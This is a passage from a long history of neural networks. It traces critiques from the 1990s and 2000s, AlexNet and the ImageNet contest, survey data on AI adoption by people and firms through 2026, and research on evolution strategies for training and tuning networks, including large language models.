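Despite his puzzlement, Breiman did not oppose neural networks. Breiman (2001) grouped them with decision trees as methods to be judged by how accurately they predict, and estimated that only 2% of statisticians worked this way. He thought the other 98% were missing out on more suitable tools.

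Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat were harsher critics, concluding in the early 1990s that the neural networks of the time were "largely inadequate" for difficult problems in perception and learning, whatever hardware they ran on. A very flexible method can learn almost anything, but what it learns depends heavily on which examples it sees, so it may need an impractical number of them. They thought the real challenge was to represent an image or a sound in a way that makes learning manageable, and that the designer would have to solve much of this in advance.

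This was a proper forecast, because it implied that faster computers alone would not help. It was partly right, in that convolutional networks did well on small data sets because their designers had built in the fact that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. The forecast failed because hidden layers could learn most of the representation themselves, given enough examples.

### Yudkowsky's example of an unoriginal idea

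Outside the field, many people still thought of neural networks as the exciting new approach to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, complained about this in a 2007 essay. He argued that people who try to "think outside the box" usually reach for a stock idea of originality, and his main example was neural networks. Outsiders had been calling them revolutionary for three decades, he wrote, and there was still no general intelligence.

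The essay contains no date and no explicit prediction, so its forecast error can't be calculated. In a related post, Yudkowsky said that thirty years without success did not prove anything by itself, and that he objected mainly to people calling the idea new. But he described himself as "no fan of neurons", and he thought a network trained by backpropagation resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. In 2008 he named neural networks and evolutionary programming as techniques that had grown more powerful over decades of tinkering. He objected there on safety grounds, because nobody could see how a network reached its decisions.

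Years later, after neural networks had succeeded, readers argued about the essay in its comments. One wrote that its opening had aged very badly, and suspected that it had left people concerned with AI safety unprepared for neural networks. Another thought the example was "unfortunately timed", because in 2007 convolutional networks had done well on only a handful of tasks, the big successes were four or five years away, and networks still lacked the necessary layouts and computing power. A third replied that Yudkowsky had simply been wrong. This reader argued that nobody had claimed the existing networks were already intelligent, so the fair test was whether the research was promising, and it was. The second reader then accepted that the essay counted against Yudkowsky's judgement of which research would work.

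Yudkowsky was right that the idea was old, but the critics had the better argument. Thirty years of disappointment could mean that the method couldn't work or that it needed computers nobody had yet built. To tell which, a forecaster in 2007 would have had to ask what was holding neural networks back.

### Hinton's diagnosis

In an online lecture, Hinton later responded to the popular account that researchers gave up on backpropagation because it could not make good use of several hidden layers. He said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. The limitation was therefore practical rather than theoretical, and Jackel and Vapnik had both misjudged it.

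As a third cause, he added that researchers usually started training with weights that were too small. In the backward pass, each layer multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of the unit's curve. The usual curve at the time had a slope of at most ¼. In a chain of single units with weights of ½, the signal shrinks at least eightfold at every layer, so less than one part in 30,000 is left after five layers. The early layers then hardly learn. Better starting weights fix this, while faster computers alone do not, and researchers could have tried such weights on the machines they had.

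Hinton also explained why the rival methods had done so well. Support vector machines suit the many statistical problems that have fewer than a hundred numbers per example, a lot of noise and a fairly simple pattern. Images and speech have far more numbers per example and a structure too complicated for a simple model, so it helps to learn several layers of features. A support vector machine cannot do this because it has only one layer of adjustable weights. In the 1990s most available data sets were of the first kind or were too small to show the difference. LeCun told Tom Mitchell in the interview series *Machine Learning* that when he joined Jackel's group in 1988, its collection of about 7,000 digit images seemed huge at the time.

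Hinton was explaining the past, and he had spent his career defending neural networks, so his account needs support from evidence of the time. Simard and colleagues provided some in 2003. Their computers were about 30 times as fast as those used for similar experiments eight years earlier, and their networks did better, possibly because the extra speed allowed hundreds of passes through the data. Training on elastically distorted images, which amounted to more data, cut the error rate of an ordinary two-layer network from 1.6% to 0.7%. They concluded that even MNIST was too small for most methods. A forecaster could have read this nine years before the revival, but the results covered only digits and did not show how much more computing and data harder problems would need.

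### Commercial use while research moved on

LeCun stopped working on neural networks in 1996, the year American banks began using the cheque reader, and did not return to them until 2002. During those years, most of the largest card issuers came to use HNC's fraud detection system, even though by 2000 NIPS submissions with "neural networks" in the title were more likely to be rejected.

Researchers and banks judged neural networks by different standards. Conference reviewers look for new ideas and methods backed by theory, and support vector machines offered both. A bank could compare its fraud losses before and after installing a network, and Breiman's questions did not affect the result. A forecaster who counted conference papers would have concluded around 2001 that neural networks were finished, as Vapnik had predicted, but one who asked the banks would have made a better forecast.

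The banks' experience showed that neural networks would survive in certain niches, but it would not have revealed what was coming. Other methods were also spreading in business. Tom Mitchell thinks decision trees were probably among the most widely used forms of machine learning in commerce by 2010, while in research neural networks had become "very scarce" by 2012.

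## How neural networks came into general use, 2012 to 2026

Neural networks were still rare in research in October 2012, when one won an image recognition contest by a margin that surprised even the organiser. Within a few years, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) was the dominant approach to AI. By the mid-2010s most people in rich countries were using it through phones and websites, usually without knowing it. Deliberate use on a large scale began with ChatGPT in November 2022.

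### The ImageNet contest

The contest grew out of a collection of pictures called ImageNet. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* tells ImageNet's history. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, had noticed that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied collections. Her earlier collection had 9,000 images. In 2007 she set out to cover almost every kind of object that has a name, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

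Image search could find candidate images, but people had to check them. Li's team calculated that the checking would take Princeton students more than 18 years. It took about two years on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay. The team published ImageNet in 2009, with 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

From 2010, Li ran an annual contest on part of the collection, with 1,000 categories and roughly 1,000 training images for each. A program could name five categories for each test image, and it made an error only if the right one was not among them. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, with very little improvement in the second year. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for any existing method.

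AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on the whole of ImageNet. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error rate of 18.2%, so it would still have won by eight percentage points.

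AlexNet has eight layers of weights, and the first five are convolutional, like those in AT&T's cheque reader. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors from the chip company Nvidia. A graphics processor contains hundreds of small processors that work on different parts of a picture at once, and they can also do the sums for many units in a neural network layer at the same time. In late 2006, Nvidia had released CUDA, software that lets its graphics processors do other kinds of work. Investors disliked the expense, and downloads of CUDA fell for three years after 2009.

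Krizhevsky and colleagues also changed how each unit computes its output. In most earlier networks, a unit passed the sum of its inputs through a curve that flattens at both ends. Where the curve is flat, its slope is close to zero, so the weights hardly change during training. AlexNet's units output zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself if it is positive, so the slope stays at 1 however large the sum becomes. In a test on a smaller network, this change let the network reach a given error in a sixth as many training steps.

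Overfitting was a serious danger. Lionel Tarassenko had told the Oxford conference in the 1990s that a network might need ten examples for each weight. By that standard AlexNet, with 60 million weights, needed 600 million images, 500 times as many as it had. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main remedies:

- They trained on patches of 224 by 224 pixels, cut from images of 256 by 256. With 32 positions across, 32 down and a mirror image of each, every picture gave 2,048 slightly different versions.
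- They used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the largest layers with a probability of one half every time the network sees an image. A unit then cannot rely on particular partners and has to learn something useful in many combinations. Training needed about twice as many steps.

When Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence, Yann LeCun stood up in the audience and called it "an unequivocal turning point". Within months Google paid $44 million for a company that consisted of Hinton and his two students.

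### AlexNet and the 1998 network compared

AlexNet's design was close to that of LeNet-5, the network used in the cheque reader. According to Understanding AI, the two had few differences except size. The table uses the version of LeNet-5 that LeCun and colleagues trained on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. The computation figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI systems.

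| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 60,000 | 60 million | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million | 20 |
| Numbers describing each image | 1,024 | 150,528 | 147 |
| Passes through the images | 20 | about 90 | 4.5 |
| Operations in training | 2.8 trillion | 470,000 trillion | about 170,000 |

LeNet-5 has about 345,000 connections, and each needs one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much work, so each connection needs six operations per image, or about 2 million for the whole network. Twenty passes through 60,000 training images therefore take about 2.5 trillion operations, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

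Training AlexNet took about 170,000 times as much computation as training LeNet-5. AlexNet was trained on 108 million images, counting repeats, which is 90 times as many, and each image took about 1,900 times as much computation because AlexNet had more connections. The gap is smaller for the network that read cheques for banks, since its developers began with 500,000 characters. If that network was trained with the same number of passes as LeNet-5, AlexNet used about 20,000 times as much computation. AlexNet had only 2.4 times as many distinct images, although they were far more detailed.

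### Why it took until 2012

Hinton blames the delay mainly on slow computers and small datasets. Li puts more weight on data than most people do, and says that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". Understanding AI credits both computing power and data, along with Hinton's persistence and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's decision to open graphics processors to other uses. These accounts come from or draw heavily on the people who supplied what was missing, so they should be checked against dates and numbers.

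Computing power was an obstacle in 1998. Understanding AI estimates that graphics processors trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. If the factor was 200, one ordinary processor in 2012 would have needed about three years to train it. If processor speed doubled every 18 to 24 months, processors became roughly 130 to 650 times as fast between 1998 and 2012, so a single 1998 processor would have needed roughly 400 to 2,000 years.

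But a large company could use many processors at once. Epoch AI lists two language models from June 2007, one that took 1.6 times as many operations to train as AlexNet, on 400 processors, and one that took 3 times as many, on 1,500. They were not neural networks and learned mainly by counting sequences of words, which is easier to divide among many machines than training a neural network. Still, a company with that much computing power could probably have trained something like AlexNet in 2007 if it had had the pictures.

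The labelled pictures did not exist in 2007. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that labelled image collections had, until recently, usually held tens of thousands of images. Researchers could have known that this was too few, because in 1998 LeCun and colleagues had trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits and found that errors were still falling as the training set grew. However, the 2010 and 2011 contests suggest that more data was not enough on its own, since contestants had over a million labelled images and the winning support vector machines gained little from them.

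The contribution of new techniques is the hardest to measure. Krizhevsky and colleagues removed some of AlexNet's features one at a time, and none of those changes alone explains the result. Using two graphics processors to train a larger network cut the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, as did normalising the units' outputs. Changing how the network summarised neighbouring units cut it by 0.3 points. The simpler activation curve mattered more for its effect on training speed. If it made AlexNet six times as fast to train, training with the older curve would have taken about a month instead of less than a week. The three researchers write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without the simpler curve.

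Better techniques can also substitute for computing power. By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation, a saving equivalent to eight to eleven years of faster processors at the rates of improvement assumed above. An engineer who knew these techniques could therefore have matched AlexNet on much older machines. But researchers needed the later, faster machines to discover the techniques, because they found them by running huge numbers of experiments.

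The 14 years between the two networks divide fairly neatly into three delays. It took about nine years for even a large company to have enough computing power, two more for ImageNet to be ready, and three more for somebody to combine that computing power and ImageNet with a suitable network. Computing power accounts for the largest share partly because it is counted first. Data would have caused a similar delay if computers had been faster, since ImageNet relied on web image search and Mechanical Turk, and neither was available in 1998. Better judgement could easily have saved only the last three years.

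This also helps settle whether the conventional wisdom of the 2000s was wrong. Understanding AI concludes that it was, but one reader replied that it was right because the components worked only in combination. The reader has the better case up to about 2007, when sceptics could cite results to support their view. By 2011 the evidence was changing. IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, had trained convolutional networks on four graphics processors to recognise digits and traffic signs, and the best error rate on MNIST was below 0.3%.

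Krizhevsky and colleagues forecast that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics processors). They gave no date, so the forecast has no measurable error, but it described the next decade well. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, took a billion times as much computation to train as AlexNet. That is a doubling about every five months for almost 13 years, and it came mostly from buying more processors rather than waiting for faster ones.

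### Neural networks inside everyday products

Speech recognition adopted neural networks slightly before image recognition did. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network on speech, and the results surprised him. He told about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free card, but the company refused. Google put a deep network into Android's voice search in 2012, and Apple moved its voice assistant, Siri, to neural networks in 2014.

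Machine translation followed a few years later. Older systems looked up phrases in large tables and assembled the pieces, while a neural system converts the whole sentence into numbers and uses them to produce the translation one word at a time. Researchers had working versions in 2014, one of which took about 120 times as much computation to train as AlexNet, according to Epoch AI. Google began to use neural translation in September 2016, for Chinese into English, and added more languages that November. Fifty-eight years earlier, the New York Times had described instant spoken translation as only one difficult step beyond the perceptron.

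Other uses were less visible. By 2016 YouTube was using deep networks to choose videos for its viewers. Phone makers used networks to find the outline of a person in a photograph so that the phone could blur the background. In 2017 Apple sold a phone that unlocked when it recognised its owner's face, and part of its processor was designed specially for neural networks. Neural hardware had finally reached ordinary homes, though as part of digital chips, which DARPA's panels had rated poorly in 1988.

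Neural networks reached mass use inside products in about 2015, give or take two or three years. Android voice search existed in 2012, but many smartphone owners never used it, and some people did not yet have a smartphone. By 2017 it was hard to use a recent phone, a large video site or an online translator without using a neural network. The date could be much earlier if a network that runs at the bank counts as part of a credit card, since most American cardholders depended on one by about 2000. The 2015 date is about 27 years after the first commercial systems.

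### Forecasts about Go that came too late

Some careful forecasters underestimated how fast neural networks would progress after 2012, the opposite of the mistake market analysts made in the 1990s. The clearest case is Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid. In 2014 the best programs could beat a professional only with a head start of several stones.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired in May 2014 that it might take ten years for a computer to win without a head start, though he said he did not like making predictions. In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year. If that continued, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

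In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. The win came eight years before 2024, the year used to measure both forecasts, so each has an error of −8 years. Bostrom's error is −7 years if the event is instead AlphaGo's victory in May 2017 over Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

Both forecasts were careful. Bostrom extended a measured trend and said that his forecast depended on the trend continuing, and Coulom knew the programs as well as anyone. But the trend came from programs that judged a position mainly by playing it out to the end many times, partly at random. AlphaGo kept a search of this kind and added deep networks that suggested good moves and estimated who was winning. Convolutional networks suited Go because a position is a small grid, much like an image. Epoch AI estimates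 that training the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee also took about 4,000 times as many operations as training AlexNet. In 2014, the most relevant evidence was in image recognition, and a forecaster who watched only Go programs would have missed it.

### ChatGPT and deliberate use

The company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, to the public on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous number of examples to continue text, then trained further to make its answers useful. Most of the technology already existed. OpenAI had described an earlier model, GPT-3, in May 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 660,000 times as much computation to train as AlexNet. For the next two and a half years, GPT-3's users were mostly programmers and companies, whereas ChatGPT was free and needed no programming.

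OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users a year after the launch and 800 million in October 2025. By then AI companies were also selling agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the mistakes. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives a small example of deliberate use. Simon Willison, a programmer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a spreadsheet of official figures on AI use, and it produced an up-to-date chart of them.

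Surveys of individuals show how fast generative AI spread. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, reports that about 41% of Americans used generative AI for work in November 2025, with the fastest growth in the latest quarter. The figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which also found that about 45% of adults under 65 used generative AI for some purpose in August 2024 and about 55% a year later. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, found that about a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used it in 2025. Roughly 40% of those aged 16 to 24 used it for formal education, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu.

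Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or code, and nearly all the popular ones are neural networks. These surveys are therefore a good measure of neural network use, even though hardly any respondents would say they use neural networks.

### How many firms use AI

Surveys of firms are harder to interpret because they ask about AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, defines AI as systems that use technologies such as text mining, machine learning or deep learning. A firm that sorts its customers with a decision tree would count as using AI under that definition, even if it used no neural networks. Conversely, a shop that takes card payments relies on a neural network to detect fraud, but its owner would be unlikely to report this as using AI.

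The US Census Bureau has the longest frequent series. Every two weeks it sends a questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses, which asks whether they used AI in the last two weeks. Willison traces three versions of the question:

- From September 2023, the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services". Its examples were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition.
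- From 17 November 2025, it asked about AI "in any of its business functions", with the same examples. This version includes uses such as writing emails or keeping accounts.
- From 19 October 2026, it asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. An executive order had required the new name.

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that, under the first wording, use grew from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The second wording immediately gave a figure of about 17%, so much of the apparent jump came from the change in wording. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that copies the Bureau's results, gives 17.3% for the first half of November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. After the name was changed to "Super Intelligence", the figure was 24.2%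 and then 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have confused many businesses.

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. Averaged over six surveys to October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. Use also varies by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI in early May 2026, compared with around 14% in retail. Because most firms are small but many people work for large ones, the share of firms using AI understates the share of workers employed at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32% of workers.

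AI use by EU firms barely changed between 2021 and 2023, then grew quickly. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) gives the share of EU firms with at least ten employees that used AI as 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. National figures for 2025 ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8% of firms. In Finland, the share was 55% in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

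Other surveys give much higher numbers because they count different things.

| Respondents | What counts as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms with employees | AI in producing goods or services, last two weeks | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| US firms with employees | AI in any business function, last two weeks | to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms with employees | the same, under the name Super Intelligence | to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
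| EU firms with at least 10 employees | AI technologies | 2025 | 20% |
| Smaller and mid-sized EU firms | AI or algorithmic management | October 2026 | 42% |
| Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | their firm actively uses AI | early 2026 | 69% |
| US customers of the payments company Ramp | a payment for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |

The 42% comes from an EU opinion survey reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Algorithmic management includes scheduling software, which need not involve AI, and most users described their use as limited and experimental. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Ramp figure with several others. That figure has the advantage of recording actual payments. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) likewise reports that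 more than half of businesses paid for AI that month. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and payment records leave out free tools.

The Census Bureau's 25% is the best figure for the share of all American firms, because its survey is large and nationally representative and its question refers to a definite period. The higher figures are more informative about larger firms and early adopters of new software.

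### Firms' forecasts of their own use

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and their answers can be compared with later use. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% expected to use it, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that actual use at the end of June was in line with this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives the expected share as 22% around the end of 2025. Actual use from mid-May to late July 2026 was again close to the forecast, at between 20.6% and 21.8%.

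Unlike the market forecasts of 1991, these forecasts looked only six months ahead and were made by people who controlled the outcome. Extending a line on a chart did worse. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use among large firms falling from a peak of around 14% to 12%. A year later, under the broader question, use by large firms had grown from about 30% in February to over 40%. These figures can't be compared directly with Apollo's because the wording of the question changed, but it stayed the same from February onward.

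### The date of mass knowing use

A large share of people were knowingly using neural networks by about 2024, if "a large share" means a third. The United States had probably passed that level by then, and the EU was close to it in 2025. The date could be 2023 if ChatGPT's early users already count as a large share. If the threshold is half of adults, the date for the United States is 2025.

Firms were slower to adopt neural networks. At the end of 2026, almost four decades after Nestor's first customers, it was still not clear that most firms in rich countries were deliberately using them. Only a quarter of American firms reported using AI in November 2026, and a fifth of EU firms did in 2025, although more than half of Finnish firms did by spring 2026.

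### Slower change inside firms

Adoption rates are a poor measure of how much work AI does. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives for *Firm Data on AI*, and 69% said their firms used AI. More than two-thirds used it regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

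Those answers are consistent. In a 40-hour week, 1.5 hours is less than 4% of working time. If AI made people 25% more productive during those hours, and everyone in a firm used it as much as the executives did, total productivity would grow by about 1%. A manager would have trouble noticing that among the other changes over three years. The executives expected a similar gain over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4% and the number of jobs falling 0.7%.

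In a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to Tabarrok. These percentages are shares of firms, not workers, and a firm may not know how many people it would have hired without AI.

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the European association of chambers of commerce, finds that greater use of AI goes with higher labour productivity, especially where firms use it to recognise images and automate processes. This may be partly because productive firms can more easily afford new technology. Yotzov and colleagues also found more use of AI in more productive firms.

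## Evolutionary search in the deep learning period, 2012 to 2026

Neural networks spread through phones, websites and offices after 2012, while the use of genetic algorithms stayed about the same. The main reason was the amount of computation they required. Backpropagation's advantage over methods that learn only from scores grows with the size of the network. Researchers have since made evolutionary search work on networks with billions of weights, but mostly on networks that backpropagation had already trained.

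### The price of a million slopes

To improve a network, a program needs to measure how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It could run the network once, then change one weight slightly, run the network again, record the change in error, restore the weight and repeat this for every other weight. For a network with a million weights, this takes 1,000,001 runs.

Backpropagation finds the same million slopes with one forward and one backward pass, which together take about as long as three runs. If one run takes a thousandth of a second, backpropagation takes about three thousandths of a second, while trying each weight takes nearly 17 minutes. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

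Backpropagation's advantage over trying each weight grows with the size of the network. Doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the computation in a run, so backpropagation needs about twice as much computation and trying every weight needs about four times as much. Trying each weight would take about 20,000 times as much computation as backpropagation for LeNet-5, which had 60,000 weights, and about 20 million times as much for AlexNet. Koza had expected faster computers to favour evolution. They did speed up evolutionary search, but they also let engineers build larger networks, for which backpropagation had a bigger advantage.

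### How evolution strategies work

An evolution strategy changes all the weights at once, at random, and learns from the results. The original version from the 1960s compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. The version now common in deep learning makes many altered copies of a network, scores them all, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, give the update as:

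new weights = old weights + α × (1 / nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

Here n is the number of copies, or population size. Each ε is a list of random numbers, one for every weight, and σ sets how large the random changes are. F is a copy's score, and α is the learning rate.

The formula can be applied to the one-weight network from the start of this history, which has an input of 2, a weight of 0.2 and a target of 1. With σ = 0.01, two copies with ε = +1 and ε = −1 have weights of 0.21 and 0.19, and their errors are 0.1682 and 0.1922. The score is minus the error, so the bracket comes to −0.1682 + 0.1922 = 0.024. Dividing by nσ = 0.02 gives 1.2, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.12, to 0.32, which is exactly the change backpropagation made.

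The estimate becomes noisier as the number of weights grows, because each copy gets only one score for all its changes, and it is unclear which of them helped. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate the effect for a simple case in which the score rises steadily in one direction. On average the update moves the weights a distance α in that direction. It also moves them about α × √((d − 1) / n) in irrelevant directions, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of copies. With a million weights and 100 copies, the irrelevant movement is 100 times the useful movement. Making the two equal would take about a million copies, which requires no less computation than trying the weights one by one.

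Changes to a network's weights do no harm if they leave its behaviour the same. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a simple model that receives every input twice and so has twice as many weights. The problem is no harder than before, because raising the weight on one copy of an input and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount has no effect on the output. An evolution strategy is therefore limited by the number of independent ways of changing the weights that affect the score, which can be far smaller than the number of weights.

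### Learning to play games

OpenAI and Uber tested this limit in 2017 on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score, such as the points in a video game, instead of from right answers. Backpropagation loses part of its advantage here because it cannot be applied to the game itself. The usual methods try random actions and then use backpropagation to make the successful ones more likely. In a long game, it is hard to tell which of several thousand actions earned the points. An evolution strategy avoids this problem by changing the weights once and then playing the whole game with them.

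At OpenAI, Salimans and colleagues tested their method on 51 Atari games against A3C, a standard method that uses backpropagation. Their method scored better on 23 games and worse on 28. It used about three times as many frames of each game, but needed about the same amount of computation because it skipped the backward pass. The work was also easy to divide among many machines, which only had to exchange scores because each could regenerate the others' random changes from a shared list of starting numbers. Training a simulated human figure to walk took 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

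An evolution strategy of this sort estimates a slope and follows it, so it resembles a noisy form of backpropagation. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, the Uber researchers Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) tested whether a method that uses no slopes could do as well. They kept a population of about 1,000 networks, each with over 4 million weights. In every generation the best networks became parents, and each child was a copy of one parent with random noise added to its weights. The single best network survived unchanged.

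On 13 Atari games, this genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy and DQN, another method based on backpropagation, each had the best score on three, and A3C had the best score on four. The genetic algorithm took about four hours per game on one powerful desktop computer, compared with about four days for A3C and seven to ten for DQN. These comparisons are rough, since DQN trained on a fifth as many frames and A3C started from different positions.

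Two details weaken the result as support for Holland's ideas. The algorithm had no crossover, which was central to his theory. Random search also beat DQN on three of the 13 games and A3C on six, so some of the games must have been easier than they looked, or unusually hard to learn by backpropagation. On two games, the first generation already contained a network better than DQN's final one.

### Evolving a network's layout

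Backpropagation adjusts weights by small amounts, but it cannot directly decide how many layers a network should have or how to connect them, because those choices can only change in whole steps. Evolutionary search had a more natural role here. In 2018 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved network layouts for image recognition. Each mutation changed one operation or one connection. The program trained every candidate by backpropagation, scored it on images not used in training, and removed the oldest member of the population to make room. Their largest network, AmoebaNet, set a record on ImageNet, with an error rate of 3.4%, compared with AlexNet's 15.3% on roughly the same measure.

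Two years later Real and others introduced AutoML-Zero, which started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations. Evolution produced small neural networks that learned by backpropagation, much as it had rediscovered the delta rule in Chalmers's 1990 work. But people still designed the period's most important layout, the transformer, which nearly all large language models use.

Engineers can also evolve the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that runs several training jobs in parallel, replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger, and mutates their settings. The best test accuracy on a set of reasoning problems was 79.4% with 8 jobs and 81.0% with 16. In all these systems, engineers use evolution to make a few dozen choices and backpropagation to set the weights.

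### Tuning large language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to tune existing language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that the method could not handle the billions of weights in a language model. They used a population of only 30 and tuned the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

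The main alternative tested was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. Evolution strategies gave the highest accuracy on all seven models, with an average gain of 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO. They raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while GRPO hardly improved it.

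Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, could not reproduce this advantage, although they used the same code for the evolution strategy. They compared the methods on two models and four tasks, and GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points or less. Both groups tested the same two models on Countdown:

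| Model | Experiment | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The experiments differ mostly in their GRPO scores. Abdi and colleagues got far better results with GRPO, which suggests that the first comparison had a weak baseline, even though Qiu and colleagues had searched for good settings. The two groups may also have measured accuracy differently.

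Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies damaged what the model already knew. As tuning on Countdown went on, accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense fell by about 10%, while with GRPO it stayed stable. The evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that this movement caused the damage. In their experiments other abilities largely survived, and they think the earlier models had overfitted a small training set. This is plausible, because Abdi and colleagues trained on 200 examples per task.

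Ba and colleagues found that, with equal computation, GRPO improved a model's chance of getting a single answer right more than evolution strategies did. Evolution strategies did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts and only one had to be right. On the easier of the two training sets, GRPO often left a model less likely to succeed in that many attempts than before tuning, probably because it made the model's answers too similar. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also examines repeated attempts, and Ba and colleagues cite it as reaching a similar result.

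#### Why 30 copies can be enough

For a model with 7 billion weights and a population of 30, the noise formula gives √(7 billion / 30), or about 15,000, so the model moves about 15,000 times as far in unhelpful directions as in useful ones. It still improves, which implies that movement in nearly all the unhelpful directions has little effect on its performance.

Dailey and colleagues found that some of the altered copies did better than the original early in tuning. Later, all 30 copies did worse than the original in nearly every round, yet the original kept improving. Their explanation is that the random changes damage every copy by a similar amount, so the damage cancels out when the program compares the copies, and the remaining differences still point towards better weights. With their settings, the program then takes a step about an eleventh as long as the changes it tested. Because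 the damage grows with the square of the distance, the step does only about 1/120 of the damage.

This differs greatly from survival of the fittest, because none of the offspring was good enough to replace its parent. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the model toward only the best of the 30 copies, using the same small step size. This improved the model, but less than averaging over all the copies did.

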